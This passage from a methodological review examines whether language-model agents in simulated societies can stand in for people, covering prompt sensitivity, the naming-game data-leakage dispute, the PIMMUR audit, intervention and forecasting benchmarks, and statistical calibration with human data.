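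Under the proposed standard, researchers would also summarise the whole distribution of results, vary their prior assumptions, and check identifiability, meaning whether the data could distinguish between different explanations. Cooperation rates alone are often not enough to do this, because groups with different rules of behaviour can settle at the same rate.

These requirements are useful, but calling the output a posterior may overstate what it represents. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) warns that repeated sampling only looks like Bayesian inference, and that accurate predictions don't guarantee a sensible measure of uncertainty. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models update their beliefs poorly unless they reason first. The calibration test also needs a known true value, so it can reveal a faulty procedure in a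 stylised population but can't establish that the agents resemble people.

### People respond to wording too

The results of experiments with people can also depend on wording. When the psychologist Varda Liberman and colleagues called a prisoner's dilemma the "Wall Street Game", people cooperated much less than when it was called the "Community Game". Ye and colleagues accept that every empirical method is sensitive to something, but argue that other fields have developed routine checks for it, which simulations of this kind still lack.

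It also matters what the agents are sensitive to. People can infer from a moral label what others expect, so GPT-5.2 seems to respond as people do when it cooperates more after defecting is called exploitation, though the size of the effect may differ. The order of options also affects people's survey answers, but hardly by the 58 points that Bin Tareaf found in one model. It is hard to imagine a person cooperating almost always after reading four phrases in a table but less than a quarter of the time after reading them in a list.

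Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, turn this distinction into a test. An agent should ignore changes in form but respond to changes in the social situation, in a direction specified in advance. An agent that always does the same thing would pass the first part of the test but fail the second, because it would not respond to the social situation.

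In a pilot study by Greiche and colleagues, an agent manages emergency supplies at one hospital and decides whether to transfer a batch to another. The payoffs never change, but the hospitals belong either to a shared regional arrangement or to separate local ones. The researchers presented each situation in four formats. When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra transferred supplies much more often under the regional arrangement, as the researchers expected. Sol's answers were fairly stable across formats, but Terra's were not. With separate local arrangements and explicit responsibilities, Terra transferred the supplies 90 percent of the time after one prose version and less than 1 percent after the other three formats.

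No independent readers checked that the four formats meant the same thing, so some of Terra's reaction could reflect a real difference in meaning. The test also can't determine how strongly an agent should respond. If human managers would transfer supplies only slightly more often under the regional arrangement, a model that always transfers them there and never elsewhere would pass the test while greatly exaggerating the human response.

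## Are the agents interacting, or acting out an experiment they recognise?

A result that holds however the prompt is worded can still come from the model's training data. When agents behave like the participants in a famous experiment, they may be responding to one another, or each may be reproducing what it has learned about how participants behave. Researchers have argued about this most directly over the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and score when both propose the same name.

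### The dispute over the naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of one model play the naming game. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game against one other player and listed the agent's last five meetings, but did not mention that the partner kept changing or that there was a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one name by about round 15, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

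Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when single agents had no favourite. Offered the names Q and M, agents running on Llama-3.1-70B chose M first 50.8 percent of the time, or about half. After one meeting, they nearly always kept a name that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. A preference appeared only at the third choice. After two failed meetings, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. An unbiased agent would have gone back at the same rate in both cases. Over repeated meetings, this asymmetry grew into a group preference for M, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

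Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections, one of which concerns the program. In the standard naming game, two agents that choose the same name discard all others. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the study's code, which would make it trivial that agents repeat a successful name.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models may have read about coordination games in training, and so may know how such games usually go and play accordingly. To test this, they showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end "globally". Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating the successful choice. They were worse at predicting the ending, though many got it right.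 Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the published data would look the same whether the agents had developed a convention or acted out their knowledge of such games. They don't expect disguised names to help, because the models could still recognise the game from its structure. A completely new game might help, but it would also have to reveal something about people.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered both points. On the discarding rule, they say that agreement within a pair was never the puzzle. The puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one. (Their original figures also suggest that the models had a real choice, since agents kept a matched name 99.4 percent of the time, not always.)

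On the question of training, several models were also asked whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and all of them answered a single player. So when a model predicted that the game would converge "globally", it was apparently describing two players who get used to each other. Its advice to stick with the first name that worked would prevent agreement in a larger group. If agents A and B settle on F while C and D settle on J, and all four follow that advice, A and C will never match.

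Adding the obvious rule for failures doesn't solve this. If agents keep a name after a match and adopt their partner's name after a mismatch, agents A and C swap the names F and J, and the number of agents using each name never changes. Agreement has to come from how the model weighs several past meetings together, which the textbook advice leaves out.

The experiments with committed minorities are even harder to explain as recitation. Groups switched to another name once a large enough minority insisted on it, and some Llama-3.1 groups abandoned a convention without any minority. Agents following a script in which a convention forms and persists should have ignored the minority. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the names, whereas a model reciting the human literature would presumably switch at around a quarter. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that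 the share also varies with population size.

Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination from training data can ruin other experiments. They chose the naming game partly because none of its names is the right answer. When they informally tried the ultimatum game in early 2024, the explanations most models generated attributed their choices to the existing literature.

The reply works well against the idea that agents follow a memorised course of events, but less well against the more modest objection that the habits each agent brings to a meeting come from training, because everything a model does comes from training in some way. Bin Tareaf's shuffled lists of names, which delayed agreement without preventing it, also suggest a mixture of prior preference and real interaction. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. The original study explicitly does not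 treat its agents as stand-ins for people, and a convention among AI agents still counts as a convention wherever their habits came from. It would be harder to learn about people from the same experiment, since the agents may have picked up those habits from accounts of what people did.

### Six principles

Psychologists had this problem with human participants long before it arose with language models. Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment from which participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find, and those who notice them may behave accordingly. In 1959 the psychiatrist Martin Orne reported an effect that appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Knowledge of the field also matters, as economics students are more likely than others to play a coordination game as the theory predicts.

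*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) extends this concern to the whole field of simulated societies. PIMMUR stands for six requirements for studies that draw conclusions about human society, not for studies of how groups of machines behave. The last column shows how many studies met each requirement in an audit published in September 2026, excluding those that gave too little information.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a violation | Studies that comply |
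|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | Agents choose friends from a list of names and friend counts | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do | One agent reads that ten others chose A, but the ten don't exist | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and digest what has happened | Agents in a rumour chain only rephrase the latest message | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not dictate the behaviour under study | A study of false news tells its agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
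| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out the hypothesis | Agents play Sugarscape, a simulation so famous that models easily identify it | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with human data | Researchers compare a simulated network only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Whether a persona counts as steering depends on the research question. Making most agents very selfish would skew the results of a general study of public goods games, but it is appropriate in a study of how selfish people play them.

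For the audit, the researchers registered a plan in advance, searched four databases in July 2026 and used three language models to screen the results. This produced 576 studies from 350 papers, of which 91.1 percent of the studies broke at least one principle and only 14 met all six. The researchers regard their compliance figures as upper bounds, because studies that don't publish their prompts probably comply less than those that do. Some of the requirements are also easy to meet. For example, assigning an agent a role is enough to satisfy the Profile principle.

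To test Unawareness, they gave the studies' own prompts to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each to name the experiment and the phenomenon. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases. Among studies with usable prompts, every bargaining game was recognised by at least half the models, but no study of crowd movement was. When asked whether each prompt steered agents towards the expected result, the same six models said yes for 50.6 percent of prompts on average.

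### Auditing the audit

The figure for steering is the least reliable. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.49, which is moderate, and individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. The models tended to count personality descriptions as steering, whereas the human judges accepted them as a legitimate way to make agents differ. The models also disagreed with one another, so the 50.6 percent figure averages very different results. GPT-5.6 Terra counted 72 percent of the prompts as steering, and Gemini 3.7 Flash counted 27 percent.

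The headline figure of 91.1 percent doesn't depend much on those opinions. Nearly 64 percent of the studies with enough information fail the Realism test alone, which depends only on what a study compared its results with. Language models extracted this information too, but that required less judgement.

The recognition rate may overstate what models notice while playing, because asking a model whether a prompt replicates a social experiment strongly hints that it does. Barrie and Törnberg's questions have the same drawback. The audited papers appeared before June 2026, so some of the newer models may also have been trained on the studies they were asked to identify, which the agents in those studies could not have been. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models had recognised 50.8 percent. *The PIMMUR Principles* interprets the rise as a sign that more capable models make worse participants,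 which is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of papers.

### Five experiments run again

The researchers then repeated five published simulations, first in their original form and then with the violations removed. They chose studies that had released their code, made claims about human behaviour and broke either Minimal control or Unawareness. The five repeats can therefore show how such violations may affect a simulation's results, but not how many of the 576 results would change.

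In the first simulation, 30 agents talked about a false news story for 20 rounds. The original prompt told them that people often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should do the same. At the end, 56 percent believed the story, compared with 33 percent when that instruction was removed. The gap narrowed to 16 points when the researchers rephrased the prompts. The instruction was therefore responsible for a large part of the original result.

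The behaviour that replaced the confirmation bias wasn't obviously more human. Without the instruction, agents often asked for independent verification and drew more on facts from their training. When the story was a scientific falsehood, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, nearly every group rejected it unanimously within five rounds. Many people would not know enough about hurricanes to do that. Removing the instruction can show that it caused the bias, but the comparison includes no human data, so it can't show that the new behaviour is closer to what people do.

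The second simulation tested social balance, a theory proposed by the psychologist Fritz Heider in 1946. A group of three is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later version also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original simulation, each agent's prompt listed who liked whom, and the agent chose whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. In the new version, agents had personalities, talked as a group and described their opinions freely, and they were not told how the other two felt about each other. The researchers ran each version 640 times, ten times from every possible starting arrangement. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 61 to 34 percent.

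In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message down a chain. The original prompt asked each to repeat it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message lost its meaning significantly faster (regression coefficient 0.011, P < 0.0001). The researchers also tried asking agents to be as inaccurate as possible. They report no difference between that condition and the neutral one, but the test gave P = 0.079 and they ran no equivalence test. Whether the original wording was a flaw is also debatable, since people who play this game usually try to pass the message on correctly.

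The fourth simulation concerned the herd effect. In the original version, an agent answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions after reading a list of other agents' answers. In the new version, it had to learn the other agents' views by talking with them, and the researchers had told those agents to favour a particular answer. The agent gave up its own answer less often in the new version. The odds ratio between the two versions was 1.54, which is roughly the difference between switching 40 percent of the time and 30 percent, so a good deal of herding could remain.

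The fifth result, from a simulation of how social networks grow, survived. In the original version, newcomers chose friends from a list showing how many friends everyone already had. This produced a broad distribution, in which a few agents have very many connections and most have few. In the new version, each newcomer talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose friends on that basis. With 300 agents, this takes 44,850 conversations per run, so the researchers could not repeat the original study's 2,500 agents. The broad distribution appeared again, and the exponent describing its tail was 2.13 instead of 1.90. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval, from −0.37 to 0.84, does not rule out a sizeable one.

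The paper's abstract says that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under the six principles, but its figures are less dramatic. Two effects shrank by about two fifths, messages decayed faster, herding weakened and the network kept its shape.

### Does recognition change what agents do?

A model can recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour. In an ablation of the social balance simulation, the researchers introduced each change separately to see which ones mattered. Interaction on its own made almost no difference. Adding different personalities lowered the share of balanced outcomes by 14 percentage points, and the change labelled Unawareness lowered it by 26, about as much as the complete redesign. They conclude that the original agents had been repeating what they knew of sociology.

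The ablation can't quite establish that, because the Unawareness change made Heider's theory harder to recognise by no longer telling agents how the others felt about each other. An agent that doesn't know its friend dislikes someone has no reason to take sides, whether or not it recognises the theory. People without that information would presumably form fewer balanced groups too. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the information in the prompt while disguising the theory, or by removing the information while naming the theory.

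The agents' written reasoning gives some support to the idea that they recognised the experiment. In the original version, agents frequently mentioned Heider's theory when they decided whom to like. In the new version, agents that had befriended two mutual enemies typically remarked on the imbalance but kept both friends, so at least some of them knew about the conflict and did not resolve it as the theory predicts. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

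Other experiments compare recognition with behaviour more directly. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) asked models to identify the studies they were taking part in and checked whether they reproduced the human results. One study concerns the Knobe effect, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is beneficial. One model identified the study every time and another only 5 percent of the time, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. Both models usually recognised a trust game, but neither behaved like the human players. Bin Tareaf likewise found that recognition did not predict behaviour.

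Recognition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a human-like result, and the rate of 65.2 percent is not the share of simulations that recognition has spoiled. Training data could still distort the results, because a model may have absorbed the usual answer to a question without being able to say which study it came from. The studies in these comparisons also mostly concern individual judgements or short games, so a long simulation with many agents could turn out differently.

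*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) looks at what happens when the prompt names the experiment. One of its tasks adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants give an obviously wrong answer before the real participant replies. Here the other participants are scripted agents. The paper uses the term "paradigm-label gating" for an effect that appears if and only if the prompt names the experiment. That pattern would be hard to explain if the agent were only responding to its peers. But the model need not be recalling Asch's results, because a phrase such as "conformity experiment" can work as an instruction to conform.

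A more decisive test would use a model that cannot have read about the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose makers present it as a language model from 1930. This would provide some of the control over training data that Barrie and Törnberg consider necessary. If groups of such agents still formed balanced relationships, they could not have learned to do so from Heider, who published his theory in 1946, but they might have learned it from the much older saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. These models are also small (4 to 13 billion parameters), and small models have mostly been poor substitutes for people in games that last several rounds.

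## Can a simulation predict the effect of an intervention or the course of real events?

A model that recognises a famous experiment can often give its result, but agents built on that model may produce a different result when they act the experiment out. Neither giving the result nor reproducing it guarantees that the model can forecast real events outside an experiment. These are three separate tasks. In the first, the model gives the direction of an intervention's effect, such as whether players contribute more to a common project once they can punish one another. In the second, agents play the game with and without punishment, and the researcher compares their contributions. In the third, the model receives an account of a real dispute up to a certain date and estimates what will happen next.

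### Stating an effect and acting it out

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two tasks on a benchmark called REFLEX, which contains 30 interventions from classic studies in six areas, from experimental economics to cultural evolution. Each intervention changes one thing, such as whether players can see one another's wealth or may talk before they draw on a shared resource. The groups are small, often eight agents acting for eight rounds. The agents have the personalities, ages and education of real survey respondents, and are never shown the name of the study or the expected result. The team ran every task on eight models, with five different samples of agents for each.

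The score is the share of results in the same direction as the human study minus the share in the opposite direction. Perfect agreement would score 1 and random guessing about 0.

| Model | Stating the direction | Simulating the effect |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 |
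| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 |

Every model does significantly better at stating effects than at simulating them. GLM-5.3's score of 0.453 means that 66 percent of its simulated effects had the right direction, 21 percent had the wrong one, and the rest showed no difference.

The first column may overstate the models' ability, however, because the expected effect is an increase in 27 of the 30 tasks. A model that always predicted an increase would score (27 − 3)/30 = 0.80, which only GLM-5.3 beats. The gap may therefore partly reflect easy questions, but the low scores in the second column are a problem either way.

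To check that the games allow the right results, Zheng and colleagues told GLM-5.3 exactly how each game works and had it write simple rules for the agents. Agents following these rules scored 0.853, so the right results are attainable. The same model does far better writing the rules than playing the games, though the comparison isn't quite even, because the players saw only their own surroundings and had no overview of the game.

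Giving the agents the model's own prediction raised GLM-5.3's score only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could be chance. The score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of the instruction that assigns the agents their roles. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the two tasks, but even the best wording left the simulation well short of 0.847.

### Where an effect can get lost

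Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a bias cascade. An intervention changes people's circumstances and beliefs, the beliefs lead to actions, and the actions combine into a collective outcome. Errors can enter at each step and grow at the next, as they illustrate with two small constructed examples.

Suppose an intervention raises the share of people who think cooperation benefits them from 1/4 to 3/4, and the simulated agents' beliefs change in exactly the same way. If people cooperate when they think it benefits them and not otherwise, their cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. But if the agents are so agreeable that they always cooperate, the intervention doesn't change their cooperation at all.

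In the second example, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the first player repeats that choice in round two. The second player does the same unless the intervention reveals the first player's choice. People who see it copy it, while agents who see it choose the opposite. Every individual still picks 1 half the time, so comparing individual behaviour would show no difference between people and agents. But the intervention raises the rate of coordination from 50 to 100 percent among people and lowers it from 50 to 0 percent among agents.

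The benchmark's runs contain similar failures. In one task, twelve agents read and vote on a comment that starts with a score of −1, 0 or +1. All twelve voted it up every time, so the initial score made no difference. In another task, an innovation should spread further through a clustered network than through a random one. In both networks of a published run, half of the agents that heard about the innovation adopted it. But only 8 of 14 agents in the clustered network heard about it, because agents at the connecting points did not adopt it and so did not pass it on.

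Punishment in the public goods game is one of the successes. It raised last-round contributions for all eight models, by about 35 percentage points on average, whereas it lowered them in several of SILICA's small models. In one published run without punishment, contributions fell from 46 percent of the endowment to nothing in five rounds. Contributions decline in this way among people but almost never did among SILICA's models. A single run of four agents is weak evidence that newer models reproduce this decline.

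If errors accumulate, effects that take more steps should be harder to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues graded each task by the number of steps between the intervention and the outcome, and simulations tended to do worse on the longer ones. Accumulating errors are a plausible explanation, but the results fit it only loosely. In 90 percent of runs, simulations reversed the effect of letting agents choose whether to join a public project, a task with only two steps. Yet they got the effect right in every run of a four-step task in which groups shared solutions only occasionally. The grading also involved some judgement, and nobody can check where a given simulation went wrong because the original studies did not record what participants believed.

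### When doing nothing counts as a match

REFLEX scores only the direction of an effect. An equivalence test would be stricter, but *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that such a test has a blind spot when the human effect is small.

Suppose that a message raises people's intention to act by 0.03 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03, and that the margin is 0.10. A program that ignores the message has an effect of exactly zero. It passes the equivalence test if

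|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

Here the left side is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, so the program passes. If the human effect were 0.35, the left side would be 0.40 and the program would fail. In the first case, a simulation could pass the test without responding to the message at all, and a researcher can work this out before running one.

Conversely, if the human study is so imprecise that 1.645 times its standard error exceeds the margin, no independent simulation can pass, however good it is. With a margin of 0.10, a human experiment with two equal groups needs about 540 people in each to avoid this.

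Shao and colleagues found the first problem in a real experiment, in which Americans read that 79 percent of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed participants' intention to speak up about it (0.007 standard deviations) but raised their estimate of what others believe by 0.351. Claude Sonnet 5.5, playing personas built from the participants' earlier answers, matched the effect on intentions, but a program that always predicted no change would have matched it too. Two open-weight models also matched it, even though their effects were in the opposite direction. The program would have failed on beliefs, where Sonnet's answers moved by only 0.065, about a fifth of the human change. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise beliefs after seeing the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

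They also simulated groups of five in which each member holds some facts that the others lack, with and without an AI facilitator to help them talk. Human groups brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts with the facilitator. Groups of Sonnet agents gained only 1.0, but they already brought up 27.2 facts without it, so they could gain at most 2.8. Mistral's groups brought up 1.8 fewer facts with the facilitator than without.

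### Forecasting real events

The third task is to forecast real events, with no intervention. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five events from different domains: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan (public controversy), the conflict between the United States and Iran (geopolitics), the American ruling on TikTok's sale or ban (technology policy), the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq exchange (financial markets), and the escalation of American tariffs (trade). Each event has 25 prediction dates, for a total of 125. For each date, a model reads a timeline of news and public opinion up to that point, then estimates how likely certain developments are within a given period and when others will happen.

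Because the events had already happened, a model might remember them instead of predicting them. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced all names and shifted the dates in each event by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three language models then tried to identify each event, and the team revised the text until none could name it. Restoring the real names and dates raised the score for probabilities by only one point on average. This suggests that remembered names contribute little, although a model that had already recognised a disguised event from its plot would not benefit from the real names. *SocietyBench* calls the disguised events "counterfactual", but only their names and dates differ from reality. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

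GPT-5.5 scored 75.0 overall, Gemini 3.5 Flash 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 66.3, and the other three models scored between 63.4 and 63.7. On the probability questions, answering 50 percent every time would score 50 out of 100, and projecting from how often similar things had happened before scored about 54, so the models do contribute something.

The scoring rewards exaggerated certainty because a model loses points in proportion to the distance between its probability and the outcome. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a model that predicts 70 percent loses 42 points on average, while one that predicts 100 percent loses only 30. Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with rules that reward accurate probabilities, and the models' ranking did not change.

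The test also included MiroFish, a program that makes forecasts by running a simulated society. It scored 63.1, while the model it runs on, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 63.4 without simulation. So the simulation didn't help here, though this was one program running on one of the weaker models.

### Seven tests of SocioVerse2

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a system that lets researchers assemble a population, feed it dated news and statistics, and split a run in two to try out an intervention. They tested it in seven case studies.

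| Case | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classic agent-based models | The rules of those models | Agreement of 0.885 to 0.900, against 0.911 between runs of the rules themselves |
| Opinion in three social movements | Attitudes in 1,000 users' real tweets | Best correlations 0.61 to 0.76, against 0.45 to 0.73 for rules alone |
| Segregation in Chicago | The 2010 census | About half of the lost Black–White segregation returns |
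| Drug procurement in China | Firms that won past tenders | Agreement score of 0.790, against 0.784 for an earlier simulator |
| Consumer confidence in the US, EU and Japan | Official indices | Correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 |
| American purchasing managers' index | The official index | Average error of 0.892 points, against 0.894 for repeating last month's figure |
| Car brands in Germany | Vehicle registrations | Average error of 0.44 percentage points |

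Only the first case uses the rules of older models as its standard. It shows that language models can replace Schelling's hand-written agents, but it does not test whether either resembles people. The other six use records of what people or firms did, but these comparisons are not equally informative. In the German case, the researchers adjusted the simulated shares using the same registration figures they then compared them with, and they say this is not a forecast. The procurement agents are not language models and developed their strategies through reinforcement learning. The Chicago simulation starts from the real map with 15 percent of households moved at random, so most of the real segregation pattern is already present. One of the simple rules that Zhang and colleagues tried came closer to the census figure for Black–White segregation, but it exaggerated the segregation of Asian residents.

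The most demanding tests use months after the model's training data ended. For American consumer confidence, the simulation had an average error of 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best statistical forecast, but over only three months. For the purchasing managers' index, tested over 32 months, the simulation's error was practically the same as that of assuming no change. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 17 of 29 months (58.6 percent), compared with 15 (51.7 percent) for market forecasters.

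Trying out interventions is a main purpose of the system, but none of the seven cases compares an intervention's simulated effect with its real one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison between two branches of a run holds only under the simulation's own assumptions, and that claims about real effects need outside evidence. These tests therefore give the least support to claims about policy, which also need the strongest robustness audits.

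### Is a correct prediction evidence about people?

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* distinguishes three mechanisms that could lead a simulation to get an effect right. Punishment in the public goods game can illustrate them. The model may be repeating what it learned in training about such games. The agents may be playing the part that the prompt seems to ask for when it mentions punishment. Or they may be reacting to one another and contributing more because they lost points. All three can raise contributions, so a correct result doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

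In SILICA's games with altered payoffs, agents that follow a familiar script may carry on with it when the incentives change. The Lucas critique in economics describes a related problem, that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another because people adapt. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) similarly argues that simulated respondents' averages may look right even though the respondents would react wrongly to a new treatment.

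Suppose a campaign raises support for a law from 40 to 50 percent. A simulation that gives 45 percent before and after the campaign is only 5 points off on each figure but misses the effect. One that goes from 60 to 70 percent is 20 points off on each figure but gets the effect right. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found that, in practice, the settings that made simulated answers most realistic did not give the most accurate effect estimates, and that tuning for realism could make those estimates less accurate.

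The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the study that impressed Anthis and colleagues and has since appeared in *Nature*. It covers 70 survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions correlated highly with the measured effects, even in studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended, so memory of the results can't explain those successes. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

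The position paper accepts this result, but only as forecasting. An ordinary randomised experiment doesn't reveal the mechanism behind an effect either, but its result is about people because its participants are people. For a simulation's result to tell us about people, the simulation needs either a tested account of how it works or a good record on similar questions. GPT-4 has such a record for survey experiments, but REFLEX gives little reason to expect one for untried policies in a society of interacting agents.

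Even for surveys, the measured accuracy of a simulation depends on the test. Shao and colleagues re-examined the 156 main comparisons in the archive with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4's predictions matched 58 of them, whereas always guessing zero would have matched 72. But 16 of GPT-4's matches were on comparisons where a guess of zero failed, and an equally noisy simulation with no response to the treatments would have matched only one or two of these. GPT-4's predictions therefore contain information about which treatments work but exaggerate their effects. When Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's predictions using the human results from the other studies, the number of matches rose to 76.

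### Two ways to use human data

That rescaling is a simple case of correcting a simulation with human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two broader strategies for getting valid estimates, each requiring different human data.

The first is heuristic validation, which requires human results from comparable experiments. A researcher checks that the simulation reproduces those results, then trusts it on a related question without recruiting human participants. Most researchers defend their simulations this way, but the method offers no statistical guarantee. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none.

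Small errors can also mislead a researcher if they are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose two equally large political groups each donate 10 dollars on average, and a model predicts 11 for one and 9 for the other. The overall average is correct, but the predicted difference of 2 dollars between the groups doesn't exist. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know how the model's errors are distributed, which requires the human data that the simulation was meant to replace. The researcher would also have to know that the test questions were not in the training data, and the companies behind the largest models rarely disclose what those data contain.

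The second strategy, statistical calibration, needs new human data from the study itself. Some people from the target population take part, and the model predicts the answer of each of them. It also predicts the answers of many more people from the same population who don't take part. In the version called prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

human average − λ × (model's average for the participants − model's average for everyone else).

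Suppose 200 participants donate 8 dollars on average, and the model predicts an average of 11 for them and 10 for 10,000 other people. The model overestimates donations by 3 dollars, but this error affects both predicted averages and cancels out when they are subtracted. The remaining difference of 1 dollar suggests that the 200 participants happened to be slightly more generous than the population. With λ = 1, the estimate becomes 8 − (11 − 10) = 7 dollars. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the model's predictions are useless, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the participants' average.

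This correction protects against the model's bias in large samples, but so far it hasn't saved much money. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. Two large surveys showed gains of up to 14 percent. People's answers are hard to predict, and no correction can extract information that the predictions don't contain.

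Calibration can make a large difference even when the raw simulation is badly off. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) used an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. The model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39 percent of the human effect, and calibration closed the gap. The model underestimated the effect here, whereas GPT-4 overestimated those in the survey archive, so researchers can't apply a standard discount to every simulation.

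Correcting a simulated society would require human data from whole groups, because members of a group influence one another. In the facilitator experiment, the estimated effect of 2.9 facts had a standard error of 0.81, even with 70 groups of five people in each condition. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a model would be just as happy to use those data alone. Many probably would be when the data are this hard to collect.

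## Are the agents' reasoning and characters consistent, and who can judge that?

Human data can correct a simulation's estimates without revealing how the agents reached their choices, so researchers who want to use the agents' reasons as well as their decisions need another kind of test. Li and colleagues, who want simulations to reproduce people's thinking as well as their behaviour, imagine a town hall meeting about compulsory flood insurance. Agents playing rural residents, city planners, coastal residents and low-income renters all support the same subsidy. They speak of "equity" and "resilience", but nobody mentions that renters might lose their homes or that the town might have to raise taxes. An official who saw only the vote would conclude that groups with opposing interests had reached agreement, though nobody had dealt with the objections.

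### Beliefs as a diagram

Li and colleagues propose building agents from interviews. They use a language model to ask a person why they support something and what they think it affects, then to turn the answers into a graph. Each node is a concept, such as safety or fairness, and each arrow shows that the person thinks one concept influences another, whether the influence is positive or negative, and how confident the person is. Some short chains recur across interviews, such as transparency → crime rate → public safety, and the agent can reuse them on new topics.

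Suppose a researcher asks a resident about a plan to allow apartment buildings near a railway station. The resident thinks the buildings would probably bring more traffic, which counts against the plan, but might lower rents, which counts in its favour.

| What she expects | Chance that she supports the plan |
|---|---|
| More traffic, same rents | 0.1 |
| More traffic, lower rents | 0.4 |
| Same traffic, same rents | 0.5 |
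| Same traffic, lower rents | 0.9 |

She puts the probability of more traffic at 0.8 and that of lower rents at 0.5, and sees no connection between the two. Averaged over the two possibilities for rents, her chance of supporting the plan is 0.25 with more traffic and 0.70 without it. Overall it is

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.34.

Then the city announces that people in the new buildings won't get parking permits, and her probability of more traffic falls to 0.2. Her chance of supporting the plan rises to 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.61. The graph shows that this happened because the announcement changed her belief about traffic, and that her belief about rents did not change.

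Li and colleagues also outline an evaluation called RECAP, which would compare an agent's graph with the person's, check the agent's reasoning for contradictions, and alter an assumption to see whether the right beliefs change. An agent representing this resident would fail the comparison if it opposed the plan because of the architecture, which she never mentioned. It would fail the last test if it still cited traffic as its reason for opposing the plan after the announcement.

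The graph depends heavily on the interview, in which people may give reasons they have only just thought of. The graph also can't contain loops, so it can't represent two beliefs that support each other, such as distrust of developers and low expectations of what they build. Li and colleagues propose both the agents and the evaluation but report no experiments with either.

### Predicting a change of mind

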